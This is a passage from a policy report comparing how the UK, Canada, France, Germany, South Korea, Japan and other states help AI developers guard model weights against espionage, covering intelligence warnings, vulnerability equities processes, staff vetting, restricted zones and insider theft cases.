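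None of this shows how AI developers behave. Each country has only a few developers whose weights a foreign state would think worth stealing, so a government could ask them what they have done to protect those weights and offer to check. If several refused, or agreed and then did nothing, the second premise would be much stronger.

The third premise holds for only some orders. An agency that has intercepted an attacker's plans may know which account or piece of software the attacker is about to exploit, and can then give a short, precise order that the firm could not have worked out alone. Agencies also know the basics well, such as closing old accounts. They know much less about how to protect a large AI training system from a top intelligence service. RAND's experts disagreed completely about what would stop such an attacker, so a detailed legal standard would make one side's guess binding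 on firms.

The argument therefore supports letting the state give firms narrow orders in response to specific threats and requiring firms to maintain basic security. It gives much less support to a detailed rulebook for AI developers.

### Objections and replies

Critics of cyber regulation often say that it leads firms to focus on satisfying auditors instead of improving their security. The start-up's part-time security manager might spend a month writing an encryption policy and never look at the eleven old accounts. Israel's exemption for firms that already meet recognised standards would reduce duplicate work, and a good list of basic requirements would include closing old accounts. The criticism still applies to small firms with long checklists, but hardly to an order to fix one known fault.

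Privacy is a more serious problem for AI developers than for most companies because their servers may hold millions of private conversations. Israel's June text would let officials demand copies of computer data. The limits on use and retention help, as would the UK government's plan to share information internationally only with countries in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. But spies could still steal copies held in government offices. A law could address much of this risk by barring officials from removing model weights and letting them inspect customer data only on the firm's premises.

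Investors may also prefer countries that make fewer demands. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those figures concern regulation in general, so they are weak evidence about the effect of security orders. A firm that moves abroad may not escape the rules, since Afik & Co. expects European customers to demand that Israeli software suppliers meet NIS2 standards. Some investors would presumably pay more for a company whose technology is harder to steal. A fine of 640,000 shekels would hurt a start-up but barely affect a leading developer, so the burden would fall mainly on firms with less to protect.

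Finally, the agency may be wrong, and an order to disconnect a group of servers over a false alarm could ruin a month's training run. Giving the firm time to act first, as in Israel's January draft, reduces this risk, and so do Australia's tests of proportionality and feasibility. Regulators also need enough skilled staff to judge what they are ordering. The House of Lords committee on national resilience called the UK bill's scope limited and urged ministers to give regulators the resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

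All these safeguards take time, and an automated attack may be over within an hour. Waiting for the firm's reply may make an official too late to stop the attack, but acting without it may mean shutting down the wrong machines. The official would be more likely to act in time and choose the right machines if the firm had already told the agency which servers hold the weights and which it can safely switch off.

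## How firms and intelligence agencies exchange secrets

A list of the servers that hold a developer's model weights would help an agency respond to an attack, but it would also help a spy. The agency may know something the developer needs, such as the name of a recruiter who works for a foreign service. Both sides have reasons to withhold this information, and each country has its own rules on what they can tell each other.

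### Turning a secret into a warning

Warning a firm about espionage can expose how an agency learned of it. Suppose Britain's GCHQ intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer tells someone posing as a consultant to approach the server administrators at our 40-person start-up. Perhaps only five people in the foreign service knew about the plan. If GCHQ warns the start-up, and the start-up blocks the consultant the next morning, those five may realise that someone read the message and change how they communicate. GCHQ would then have protected the start-up from this approach but lost a source that could have protected many other companies.

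The information may also have come from an ally, and intelligence services normally share material on condition that the recipient asks permission before passing it on. It may also be wrong, and the start-up could sack an innocent administrator. Even if it is right, someone who hears the warning might already be working for the recruiter.

Services don't publish their exact procedures, but an officer who wants to warn the start-up would have to do roughly the following:

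1. Work out what the start-up needs to do differently. It has to be wary of this consultant, so it needs the name but not the message.
2. Look for public evidence of the same thing. The consultant's firm may have no real clients and a website that is only a month old.
3. Ask whoever owns the source, at home or abroad, what the start-up may know.
4. Write a version without the source, the date or any wording that only a reader of the original message could know.
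5. Choose how to deliver it, and arrange for the start-up to report back.

If the lead is about a compromised supplier, the agency's finished warning may give the start-up only technical details to search for, such as a file name and three internet addresses, without mentioning the supplier. The NCSC's Early Warning service automatically sends simple alerts of this kind.

An agency can send a written warning to thousands of firms once it has removed details that could identify its source. In September 2025 Canada's security service, CSIS, warned start-ups about competitions in which founders pitch their technology for prizes in China. The alert, reprinted in its annual report (CSIS, 2026), relied on public evidence, including the organisers' own boasts. One Chinese city pressed winners to set up a business there and hand over banking and passport details. Founders can act on this warning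 without knowing any secrets. But, as with NPSA's booklets, they can't learn from a public alert that a foreign service has targeted their company. Removing details about the source also sometimes removes the useful information, as Israel's sector cyber units found.

The state can also vet one or two of the start-up's staff so that they can see classified material. They can then learn much more but may not be free to share it. A head of security who learns that a supplier is compromised may be unable to explain this to the engineer who must remove its software, or to the chief executive who must pay for a replacement.

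An officer can also visit the founder and brief her. This leaves no document to leak, and the founder can ask questions. But she may misremember the answers, and she will have nothing in writing to show her board or an employment tribunal if she acts on what she heard.

### Canada's 2024 reform

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) has always been able to give companies general, unclassified advice. Before 2024, it needed a special justification to tell them anything more specific, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to CSIS Act Disclosure Authorities*. CSIS had to expect to learn something new in return, which officials call "give to get", or the disclosure had to reduce a particular threat. It could not share specific information just to help a company protect itself from spying. If CSIS knew that a foreign state was interested in a Toronto start-up's AI models,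 but had no specific plot to disrupt, it could give the start-up only general advice. In *New national security law urgently needed*, the Business Council of Canada (2024) complained that this left business leaders "fending for themselves".

Parliament changed this in June 2024. Under section 19 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (2024), CSIS can now give information to any person or organisation to help them resist threats, on three conditions:

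- A federal department or agency whose work the information concerns already has it.
- It contains no personal information about a Canadian citizen, a permanent resident or anyone in Canada, except the recipient.
- It does not name any Canadian company or organisation, except the recipient.

CSIS does not need a minister's approval for these disclosures. A late amendment added the exception that lets it talk to a company about that company. The example given in the debate, as recorded by openparliament.ca, was a foreign state's interest in acquiring a company's unique technology, which an AI developer would want to know about.

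CSIS can go beyond these limits if the public safety minister approves. The minister must conclude that the disclosure is essential in the public interest and that this interest clearly outweighs any invasion of privacy. CSIS must then report the disclosure to an independent review agency. Previously, the minister could approve such disclosures only to people inside the federal government.

The table applies the rules to the Toronto start-up. The two older justifications still exist.

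| What CSIS wants to tell the start-up | Before June 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| How foreign recruiters usually operate | Allowed | Allowed |
| A foreign state wants its model | Only to gain information or reduce a threat | Allowed if a relevant federal body already knows |
| The name of a foreign recruiter living abroad | Only to gain information or reduce a threat | Allowed if a relevant federal body already knows |
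| The name of a recruiter living in Toronto | Only to gain information or reduce a threat | As before, or with the minister's approval |
| The name of a compromised supplier incorporated in Ontario | Only to gain information or reduce a threat | As before, or with the minister's approval |

These limits protect Canadians' privacy, but they also make it harder for CSIS to warn firms about spies. If a foreign service puts its recruiter in Toronto or registers a company in Ontario, CSIS can't use the easiest route to name the recruiter or the company. The same is true if CSIS suspects one of the start-up's own employees, which is probably the warning the start-up would most want. CSIS could still name the employee as a threat reduction measure, but it would need reasonable grounds to believe that the employee's activity was a threat. It took only 16 threat reduction measures of any kind in 2025,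 and many of them may not have involved companies.

CSIS (2025) told journalists by email in October 2025 that it had made 28 disclosures under the new power in 2024. The power had existed for only about half of that year, so this was roughly one a week for the whole country. Companies received fewer than 28, because the recipients also included religious and cultural communities and other levels of government. CSIS had not yet used the minister's route to disclose anything to an outside organisation, perhaps because no case had been serious enough or because officials thought that asking a minister would be too slow. A proposed Canada Security Alliance Council, for sharing information more formally, was still "conceptual".

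The Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) present the reform as a way to share information more often. CSIS's *Deepening and expanding partnerships*, its account of outreach in 2025, does not give a yearly count of disclosures, which would show whether CSIS is doing so. The document describes newsletters, briefings for defence companies, and regular work with the Business Council and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce. The Business Council represents the heads of large companies, so a 40-person developer would be unlikely to hear much through it.

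### Outreach in Australia, Germany and the Netherlands

Australia's domestic security service, ASIO, runs a website where registered security managers can read its reports on threats. In his annual public speech in February 2024, ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, described a team of foreign spies who posed online as consultants and recruiters and offered Australians money for information. An ASIO officer let the team's leader think he was grooming another target, then revealed himself and told the leader to stop. Burgess did not name the country. The speech gave companies a real example, and the spies learned very little from it because ASIO had already confronted them.

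Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, publishes security notices to inform businesses about current methods of espionage. Each of the 16 German states also has its own service, which advises local companies. The Bavarian service has run a Cyber Alliance Centre since 2013. A company can report a suspected espionage attack to the centre in confidence, and the centre can warn other companies without naming the victim. Companies therefore have a reason to report attacks, since they can get help without their competitors finding out.

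The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, works both at home and abroad, so the staff who discover a spying plan abroad belong to the same organisation as those who would warn the targeted company. It publishes advice on espionage and talks to companies at risk. In December 2020 the Netherlands expelled two Russians with diplomatic accreditation after the AIVD found that one of them had built a network of sources in the technology sector. His interests included AI and semiconductors. An expulsion works even if the companies have poor security, but this one came after he had built his network.

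The Bavarian arrangement looks the most useful of these for a small AI developer, because it offers a nearby office that will examine the company's own problem. It is hard to say which service tells companies the most, because there seems to be no public count of secret disclosures to companies in any of the three countries to compare with Canada's 28.

### What a firm reveals when it asks for help

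When an AI start-up reports a break-in, the logs it gives an intelligence agency may show which customers send it data, when its staff work and where its model weights are stored. It may have to admit that former contractors could still log in, and explain what its unreleased model can do so that the agency can judge how much a theft would matter. If any of this became public, the start-up could lose a customer or a funding round. Its lawyer will therefore want to know whether anyone else, especially regulators or journalists, could see the information.

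In 2023, Britain's NCSC agreed with the privacy regulator not to pass on what a victim of an attack had told it unless the victim consented. The regulator also agreed to take a company's cooperation with the NCSC into account when setting fines. The start-up would still have to report a serious loss of personal data to the regulator itself.

Australia put a similar promise into law in 2024, limiting how its signals intelligence agency can use or share what a company voluntarily tells it about an incident. Regulators generally can't use that information against the company, but they can demand the same facts from the company directly. The protection also doesn't cover criminal offences.

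Freedom of information laws also differ. Britain's does not apply to MI5 or GCHQ, so a journalist can't use it to obtain a start-up's file from NPSA or the NCSC, which are part of those agencies. Australia's ASIO and Germany's BfV have similar protection. Canada's CSIS does have to answer requests, but Canadian law exempts companies' trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the difference probably matters less to a developer than it first appears.

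A UK Security Review involves more organisations than a report to the NCSC does. Innovate UK says the reviewer's report is confidential, and the officials who receive a firm's data will use it only to run, evaluate and improve the scheme. But the data can also go to the consortium that helps deliver Innovate UK's business support. Innovate UK and the business department are subject to freedom of information law. The exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive material would probably protect a list of a start-up's weaknesses, but the start-up would be relying on officials to apply them correctly.

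These promises mainly cover what an agency passes to others. A company may also worry about how the agency itself will use the information, which depends on the agency's other jobs.

| Agency | Where it sits | Does its parent organisation spy? | Can it make firms comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC (UK) | GCHQ | Yes | No |
| ANSSI (France) | Defence and security secretariat under the prime minister | No | Yes, for vital operators |
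| BSI (Germany) | Interior ministry | No, but the ministry also oversees the BfV | Yes, for critical infrastructure and other regulated firms |
| INCD (Israel) | Prime Minister's Office | No, but Shin Bet also answers to the prime minister | Yes, for most critical infrastructure |

An AI developer that has neglected its security may therefore be more wary of ANSSI or the BSI, and one with foreign government customers may prefer to keep its distance from GCHQ.

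### Keeping a flaw or fixing it

Suppose GCHQ finds a flaw in a program that the start-up's staff use to log in from home, and a hostile government uses the same program. If GCHQ keeps the flaw secret, it may be able to read that government's messages, but someone else may find the flaw and use it against the start-up. If GCHQ tells the program's maker, the maker can fix the flaw for everyone, including the hostile government.

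Keeping software flaws secret has done serious harm before. In 2017 hackers published a tool for exploiting a Windows flaw, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used for years. That May, the WannaCry attackers used it and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it.

In November 2018 GCHQ (2018) published the Equities Process, its procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds, and admitted that it keeps some secret. *The Equities Process*, by Britain's intelligence watchdog IPCO, states that GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if there is a clear and overriding national security reason. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, followed by a GCHQ board. The head of the NCSC makes the final decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why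 Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. NCSC staff take part at every stage, and GCHQ reviews each decision within 12 months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, used the process to defend keeping the NCSC inside GCHQ. He said that if the NCSC were separate, British spies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or influence what happened to them. This argument is strong, because putting the defenders in a separate agency does not stop others from collecting flaws. France's foreign intelligence service could keep a flaw without telling ANSSI. Neither France nor Germany seems to have published a process as detailed as the British one.

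The argument is less convincing to someone who doubts that NCSC staff would stand up to their colleagues. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that almost everyone involved in the decisions came from the intelligence community. Other government departments could join the GCHQ board "as required", but companies and civil society had no seat. ITPro described the three decision-making bodies as made up of industry experts, which is hard to reconcile with this. The Tech Accord's account is more specific and seems more likely to be right.

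Canada and the United States give the decision to different kinds of board. Canada's review board sits within its signals intelligence agency, CSE. One director from the agency's defensive side and one from its spying side chair the board jointly, and it tries to reach a consensus. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) describes the American process of 2017, which uses a board from several agencies under the National Security Council, with the NSA as its secretariat. The American board seems less likely to treat the matter as a dispute within one agency, though the NSA still prepares its agendas and keeps its records.

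AI weakens the case for keeping flaws, wherever the defenders sit, because it makes it easier for others to find the same ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a hostile state discovers a flaw GCHQ has kept. The chance that it does so within three years is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If AI raises the yearly chance to 40%, the three-year figure becomes

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

These numbers are invented, but if the risk has risen by even nearly this much, a review after 12 months may come too late. GCHQ could review flaws every month or two, starting with those in software that AI developers and other likely targets use.

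The best argument for a separate agency is that companies may tell it more. ANSSI and the BSI have no staff of their own who want to exploit what a company reports. But like Israel's INCD, they depend on others for intelligence. They can also face suspicion. For example, the ministry that oversees the BSI is also responsible for the federal police and the BfV, which might both have uses for an undisclosed flaw.

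Choosing between these designs is difficult without data on how readily companies report attacks under each. On current evidence, the British design looks better for an AI developer facing a top foreign intelligence service, because the NCSC has direct access to GCHQ's intelligence and some control over which flaws GCHQ keeps secret. A developer that mainly needs help with ordinary break-ins gains less from that access and might reasonably prefer a civilian agency.

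### The NSA and AI codebreaking

AI developers can now discover weaknesses that a spy agency would want for itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The US government asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three paused, but a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* says they did.

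Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. In the statement, they did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

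The NSA has the same conflict of interest as GCHQ, since it breaks foreign codes and also helps protect American networks. According to Reuters, it is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and to get a first look at significant findings. Both measures would help an agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses. But on 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption without those weaknesses. Saying nothing would have let it exploit them for longer, so its main motive may well have been defensive, though it could still exploit systems whose owners are slow to upgrade.

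The warning was hard to interpret because it left out the details. On the day the NSA called for faster upgrades, it and two other government bodies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of bitcoin plunged.

A developer in London that found a similar weakness would probably take it to the NCSC. The NCSC has promised not to put flaws that outsiders report to it through the Equities Process, according to SecurityWeek. But it made this promise about a service for reporting faults in government websites and systems. A weakness in encryption used by foreign governments would be far more valuable to GCHQ, so the developer should ask whether the promise applies before handing over the details.

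## Vetting staff, restricting sites and designating technologies

The security clearances that the NSA is considering for cryptographers at AI companies would address insider threats, which network defences mostly miss. A firewall keeps out people who have no account, but an insider has a valid password, and copying files may be part of the job. Monitoring may detect someone who copies a terabyte at night, but it can't detect a researcher who explains the company's training methods to an outsider in conversation.

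Some states therefore vet the people who work with sensitive technology. Others control entry to the sites where those people work, or put the technology on a legal list and restrict what its owner may do with it.

### What an employer can find out

Suppose our 40-person start-up in London wants to hire another server administrator. It can follow NPSA's advice on screening and confirm who the applicant is, where she studied and whether she may work in Britain. It can also ask for a basic criminal record check, which shows only convictions recent or serious enough that the law lets any employer see them. Data protection law requires a good reason for each check.

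The start-up cannot see police intelligence or MI5's files. It also cannot simply reject everyone from a country that worries it, because the Equality Act 2010 treats discrimination by nationality as race discrimination. The Act has an exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security, but a small firm acting on its own suspicions would struggle to rely on it.

German employers have less freedom. They may generally ask only about matters relevant to the job, and the works council, if there is one, must approve any staff questionnaire.

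### When Britain and Germany vet private staff

Security check clearance is Britain's main check for people who regularly handle secret material. Officials look at criminal records, credit history and MI5's records. For the most sensitive jobs, they also interview the applicant at length and talk to people who know her. An applicant must have a job that requires clearance and must be sponsored, normally by a government department or a company with a government contract. Some jobs at critical infrastructure sites also qualify for vetting.

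Germany's system is similar. The economy ministry arranges checks for companies with classified contracts, and the BfV intelligence service helps carry them out. German law also provides for checks on people in sensitive posts at vital facilities, where sabotage by an insider could do great damage.

The start-up's model weights might be worth more to a foreign army than many classified documents, but no official has classified them. The start-up's new administrator would not normally qualify for vetting in either country, then. A defence contract would make staff eligible, but only those who need government secrets to carry it out.

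Vetting intrudes on private life and takes up officials' time, so there are good reasons for this limit. But the rule depends on whose secret it is rather than on how much harm its loss would do. A purely commercial developer in London or Berlin may therefore be unable to get the government-standard vetting it would need for RAND's top two security levels.

### How a French laboratory becomes a restricted zone

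France can check people who work with know-how that is not a state secret. Its system for protecting the nation's scientific and technical potential dates from 2011, and the *Instruction interministérielle relative à la mise en œuvre du dispositif de protection* (2025) sets out the current procedure. An AI laboratory in Paris would go through these steps:

1. *Rating.* The responsible minister gives the laboratory a score from 0 to 3 for each of four risks. These are harm to the French economy, help to a foreign country's conventional forces, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism. An AI laboratory might score 3, 2, 0 and 0, for a total of 5 out of 12. Any total above zero makes it a "protected unit".
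2. *Proposal.* If there is a proven risk that someone could steal or misuse its knowledge, the minister asks the head of the laboratory to apply for a *restricted zone*. Officials may inspect the site, sometimes with the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI. They need a private firm's permission to enter its premises.
3. *Creation.* The minister signs an order that sets the zone's boundaries. The government does not publish the order in its official journal, but a copy goes up at the entrance.
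4. *Operation.* The laboratory puts up signs, controls entry and adopts a security policy for its computers. There is no national technical standard for the doors and locks, so some zones may be much easier to break into than others.

Suppose the laboratory then wants to hire a Canadian engineer. She fills in a form, and the head of the laboratory sends it to the ministry. The ministry can ask where she has travelled in the past five years, who employs her partner and what nationality her parents hold. A senior security official there gives an opinion on the minister's behalf, sometimes after an official background investigation. The head must refuse her if the opinion is unfavourable, and may accept or refuse her if it is favourable. She needs permission before she can sign her contract, and it lasts up to five years.

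Under the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2024-430 du 14 mai 2024* (2024), in force since January 2025, if the ministry does not answer within two months, its opinion counts as unfavourable. If the head of the laboratory does not answer within three months, that counts as a refusal. Nobody has to give the engineer reasons, and the head learns the investigators' conclusion but not their evidence. The ministry can also approve her on conditions, such as keeping her away from certain equipment.

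The same rules apply to remote access, so a contractor who manages the laboratory's servers from another city needs approval. This makes the French system more useful to an AI developer than one that controls only physical entry. However, when the minister creates a zone, people who already have access to the place count as approved for their first application. A spy already on the staff could keep working there until the ministry reviewed the file and withdrew approval.

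In France, entering a restricted zone without permission is punishable by six months in prison and a €7,500 fine. Giving a foreign power information that harms the country's fundamental interests is punishable by 15 years in prison and a €225,000 fine.

Private companies can have restricted zones, but the arrangement is less straightforward than for public laboratories. The minister alone decides whether to create a zone, and the company must accept the decision. Yet the company supplies the information for its rating under an agreement with the ministry, so in practice the state seems to need its cooperation. A company may also have to accept a zone as a condition of a public grant, a contract or permission to take foreign investment, so a Paris start-up that raises money from an American fund could end up with one.

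France had 931 zones in 66 institutions in 2024, 201 of them created in the previous year, according to Le SNESUP (2025), the magazine of a French academics' union. The institutions appear to be mostly universities and public research bodies, and there seems to be no public count for private companies. Gustave Gauquelin, who runs the economy ministry's economic security service, told members of parliament that the state keeps classified lists of the companies, technologies and research units it wants to protect first. The record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 73* (2026), describes AI as one of four key technologies in the national strategic review. Some French AI developers may well be on the lists.

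### South Korea's national core technologies

South Korea bases its protection on the technology rather than the laboratory. A *national core technology* is one of high technical and economic value whose leak abroad could harm national security and the economy, according to Asia Economy's *New Designation of 'National Core Technologies' Including Hydrogen Power Generation*. The industry minister designates these technologies after a government committee reviews them. When it prepares changes to the list, the ministry consults other ministries, industry associations and the companies that hold the technologies.

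Designation affects a company in several ways:

- *Security.* The company must set up protected areas, control who enters them and manage the staff who handle the technology. If it suspects a leak, it must tell the industry ministry and the investigating agencies.
- *Exports.* If the state helped pay for the research, the company needs the minister's approval to transfer the technology abroad. If it paid for the research itself, it must report the transfer first, and the minister can stop it.
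- *Foreign takeovers.* Similar rules apply when a foreign buyer wants control of the company.

The National Intelligence Service collects leads about thefts, warns companies and passes cases to police and prosecutors. Since July 2025, anyone who leaks a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won. Prosecutors used to have to prove that the person intended the technology to be used abroad, but now they only have to prove that the person knew it would be.

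According to Moon's *Addition of National Core Technologies Including Samsung and SK Ultra-Small Image Sensors*, the list covered 71 technologies in 12 fields in January 2021. Many entries are narrow, such as the image sensors of one micrometre or less that the government added that month. General-purpose AI models do not seem to be on the list. Any threshold for an AI model might be out of date within months, whereas a chip process can be defined by a size in nanometres that stays meaningful for years.

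Some AI technology does have another official status. In October 2025 the science ministry named an AI system for diagnosing heart disease a "national strategic technology", according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Confirms 'AI Heart Disease Diagnosis Technology'* (2025). But it did so under a law for fostering technologies, which is separate from the core technology list. By contrast, the act that protects core technologies also protects a category called "advanced technology", as Shin & Kim's *Definitions by Technology Category and Relevant Legislation* explains. Advanced technology status can also bring tax benefits and visas for foreign staff. It could suit an AI developer that wants legal protection without the strictest controls on exports and investment.

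### Taiwan and Japan

Taiwan also keeps a list of "core key technologies". The first version, from December 2023, had 22, including methods for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. General AI models do not appear to be among them. Under a 2022 amendment to the National Security Act, stealing a listed technology for a foreign power is punishable by 5 to 12 years in prison. People who work on these technologies with substantial government funding need permission to travel to China, and this restriction can continue for three years after they leave the job.

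Japan's law on economic security clearances took effect in May 2025. It lets the government share sensitive information about critical infrastructure and supply chains with approved companies. Employees who will see the information must first agree to a background check, including their foreign links, criminal record, debts and drinking. Clearance lasts up to ten years, and anyone who leaks the information can be imprisoned for up to five years. Because the law protects information that the government holds, an AI developer in Tokyo could not use it to vet the people who handle its own model weights.

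| Country | What brings the rules into play | Whom or what the state checks | Does it cover an AI developer's own secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Germany | Access to government secrets or certain critical sites | Individual staff | Usually not |
| France | A minister's rating of a laboratory | People who work in the zone or connect to it | It can |
| South Korea | A technology's place on a list | The company's security, exports and foreign buyers | Not clearly, for a general AI model |
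| Taiwan | A technology's place on a list | Mainly travel to China by state-funded staff | Not clearly, for a general AI model |
| Japan | Access to designated government information | Individual staff, with their consent | No |

### A theft on paper

A case at SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, shows how an insider can get around good computer security. In 2022 a Chinese employee who had worked there since 2013 printed thousands of pages about solving problems in an advanced chip-making process. She reportedly carried them out in bags over several days, then joined the Chinese technology company Huawei. Police arrested her when she flew back to South Korea in 2024, and that November a trial court sentenced her to 18 months in prison and fined her 20 million won.

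SK Hynix had banned USB drives and kept records of what its staff printed. The ban may have worked, since the employee used paper, and the records helped investigators establish what she had taken. But nobody stopped the printing or searched her bags in time. Vetting in 2013 might have found nothing, because she left for Huawei nine years later. A restricted zone would not have kept her out, since she was authorised to be there. A limit on printing by staff who were about to leave would have been more likely to stop her.

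Nobody could take model weights out this way, but the methods used to train a model could fit on a few pages or in a researcher's memory.

A Dutch case led to a longer sentence on a different legal basis. A Russian engineer who had worked at the chipmaker NXP and at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, sent technical files to a contact in Russia. He admitted copying and sending files but denied that anyone had paid him. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced him to three years in prison for breaking sanctions that forbid technical help to Russia. If he had sent the files to a country not under sanctions, prosecutors would have needed another charge. The Netherlands broadened its espionage law only in May 2025, after he had sent the files.

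### What the national figures count

South Korean police recorded 27 leaks of technology abroad in 2024, up from 22 the year before. France's economic security service recorded 750 alerts in 2025, about the same as in 2024 but three times as many as five years earlier. Its alerts also cover foreign takeovers, lawsuits and attempts to hire key staff, so the two countries' figures are not comparable. Among French defence suppliers, 80% of alerts concerned small and medium-sized firms.

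Neither country can count thefts that nobody noticed. Gauquelin attributes the French increase partly to better detection and partly to international tensions. Better detection alone can make a count rise while the problem shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that spies steal from 100 firms one year and the police discover 10% of the thefts. The next year there are only 80 thefts, but the police discover 20% of them:

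100 × 10% = 10, then 80 × 20% = 16

The official figure rises by 60% although thefts have fallen by a fifth. The SK Hynix case is in the statistics partly because printers keep records, and there would be no such record of secrets passed on in conversation over dinner. These figures are therefore evidence that insiders steal technology, but poor evidence of how often they do, or of whether restricted zones or lists of designated technologies reduce the theft.

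### Unexplained refusals and discrimination

In her Le SNESUP article, Stéphanie Rossano warns that laboratories may discriminate by nationality or ethnic origin to avoid a possible refusal from the ministry. She also describes academics who used the zone procedures to obstruct colleagues' international projects. She gives no numbers, but laboratories do have an incentive to discriminate, since one that needs someone by September may prefer a French candidate who will probably be cleared quickly.

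Nationality is also a crude guide to who will steal, so a firm that watches only its foreign employees can miss thieves. In February 2025, a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung manager, himself South Korean, to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to a Chinese company.

Even a good check will mostly flag innocent people if spies are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 10,000 applicants work for a foreign service, and that the check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 8 spies and about 200 innocent people, so roughly 96% of those flagged would be innocent.

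A ministry can answer that explaining a refusal might reveal an intelligence source, and that turning away some innocent applicants is worthwhile if a single theft would be disastrous. These arguments justify withholding some evidence from the applicant, but not from everyone outside the ministry. A refused applicant in France can appeal to an administrative court, but contesting a decision is hard without knowing the reasons for it. An independent reviewer who could see the secret file would help. In 2019 France's parliamentary office for science and technology recommended an internal appeals procedure, but according to Rossano the office never followed up on its recommendations.

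### Slower hiring and lost candidates

Computer scientists have objected to the zones. The computer science section of the Conseil National des Universités passed its *Motion relative aux Zones à Régime Restrictif (ZRR)* (2026) by 53 votes to none, with three abstentions. The section complains that a zone can now be justified by France's economic interests, a criterion that covers much of computing. It warns that extra delays discourage the best foreign candidates and that the rules cut students off from laboratories, and it would prefer new investment to new restrictions.

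In 2018 foreigners waited 34 days on average for a decision, against 16 for French applicants, according to Rossano. Those figures predate the current rules, under which a ministry can reject someone by letting two months pass without a decision. A month's wait matters more to an AI start-up whose preferred candidate has another offer about to expire than to a university that hires once a year. The critics do not say how many candidates France has lost, so the effect of the delays on hiring is unclear.

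At the June 2026 hearing, Thomas Bertin, who oversees the system at the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, argued that the zones let researchers talk freely among people they can trust and make industrial partners more willing to work with those researchers. Rossano herself accepts that the zones seem to reassure some companies. Bertin also said that officials agree on the restrictions with laboratories instead of imposing them, but the rules allow the minister to create a zone without the laboratory's agreement.

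A smaller zone would meet much of the objection. French rules already limit a zone's boundaries to what protection strictly requires. A start-up could put the servers that hold its model weights inside a zone and leave its ordinary offices outside. Only the few people who can access those servers would then need the ministry's approval. The start-up would have to design its network carefully, because a researcher who could connect to the zone from an ordinary office would need approval too.

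### Limits on changing jobs

Controlling who enters a laboratory does not stop staff from taking what they know to a new employer. Officials at the hearing described foreign states and competitors hiring away key French staff, and said that existing law did not fully deal with this. From 1 January 2027, article 33 of *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026) will require some people who work in restricted zones to declare a planned job with a foreign state, a foreign company or a French company under foreign control. The duty lasts for five years after they leave.

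The minister can block the job if there is a serious risk that the person would disclose knowledge useful for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and if this would harm France's fundamental interests. Someone who ignores the rule can face three years in prison and a €45,000 fine, and the new employment contract is void. The article provides no compensation for a person whose job the minister blocks. By comparison, a German employer that wants to stop a former employee from joining a competitor must normally pay them at least half of their previous earnings while the ban lasts.

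Jean-Michel Minovez, writing in Le SNESUP (2026) while the measure was still a bill, argued that it violated academic freedom and free movement, and that it would make universities draw up lists of their own staff, which they were not competent to do. France's national council for higher education and research rejected the bill's contested articles by 53 votes to 6, with five abstentions, but Parliament still passed the job-change rule.

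Bertin called the measure proportionate because it applies only to experienced people with critical knowledge, in zones created to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It exempts people on doctoral and postdoctoral contracts. Bertin told the hearing that researchers from EU countries would also be exempt, but under the final text the exemption depends on the new employer. A French researcher can join a German-owned company in Berlin without declaring it, but a German researcher may have to declare a move to a company in California.

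The rule probably won't cover most AI researchers. If their laboratory is a restricted zone only because of its economic or conventional military value, they can join a foreign competitor without telling the minister. A researcher who trains models to design proteins might be covered if the ministry thinks the work could help someone make a biological weapon. So the rule restricts fewer people than its critics feared, but it leaves France with little power to stop a foreign AI company from hiring the people who know how a French model was trained.

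## What AI developers in these countries receive today

Most of the help available to AI developers is also available to other technology companies. A start-up in London can apply for a Security Review, one in Toronto can receive a warning from CSIS, and one in Paris may work inside a restricted zone, but nobody designed these measures with model weights in mind. Help specifically for AI developers is newer, and much of it is still guidance or research.

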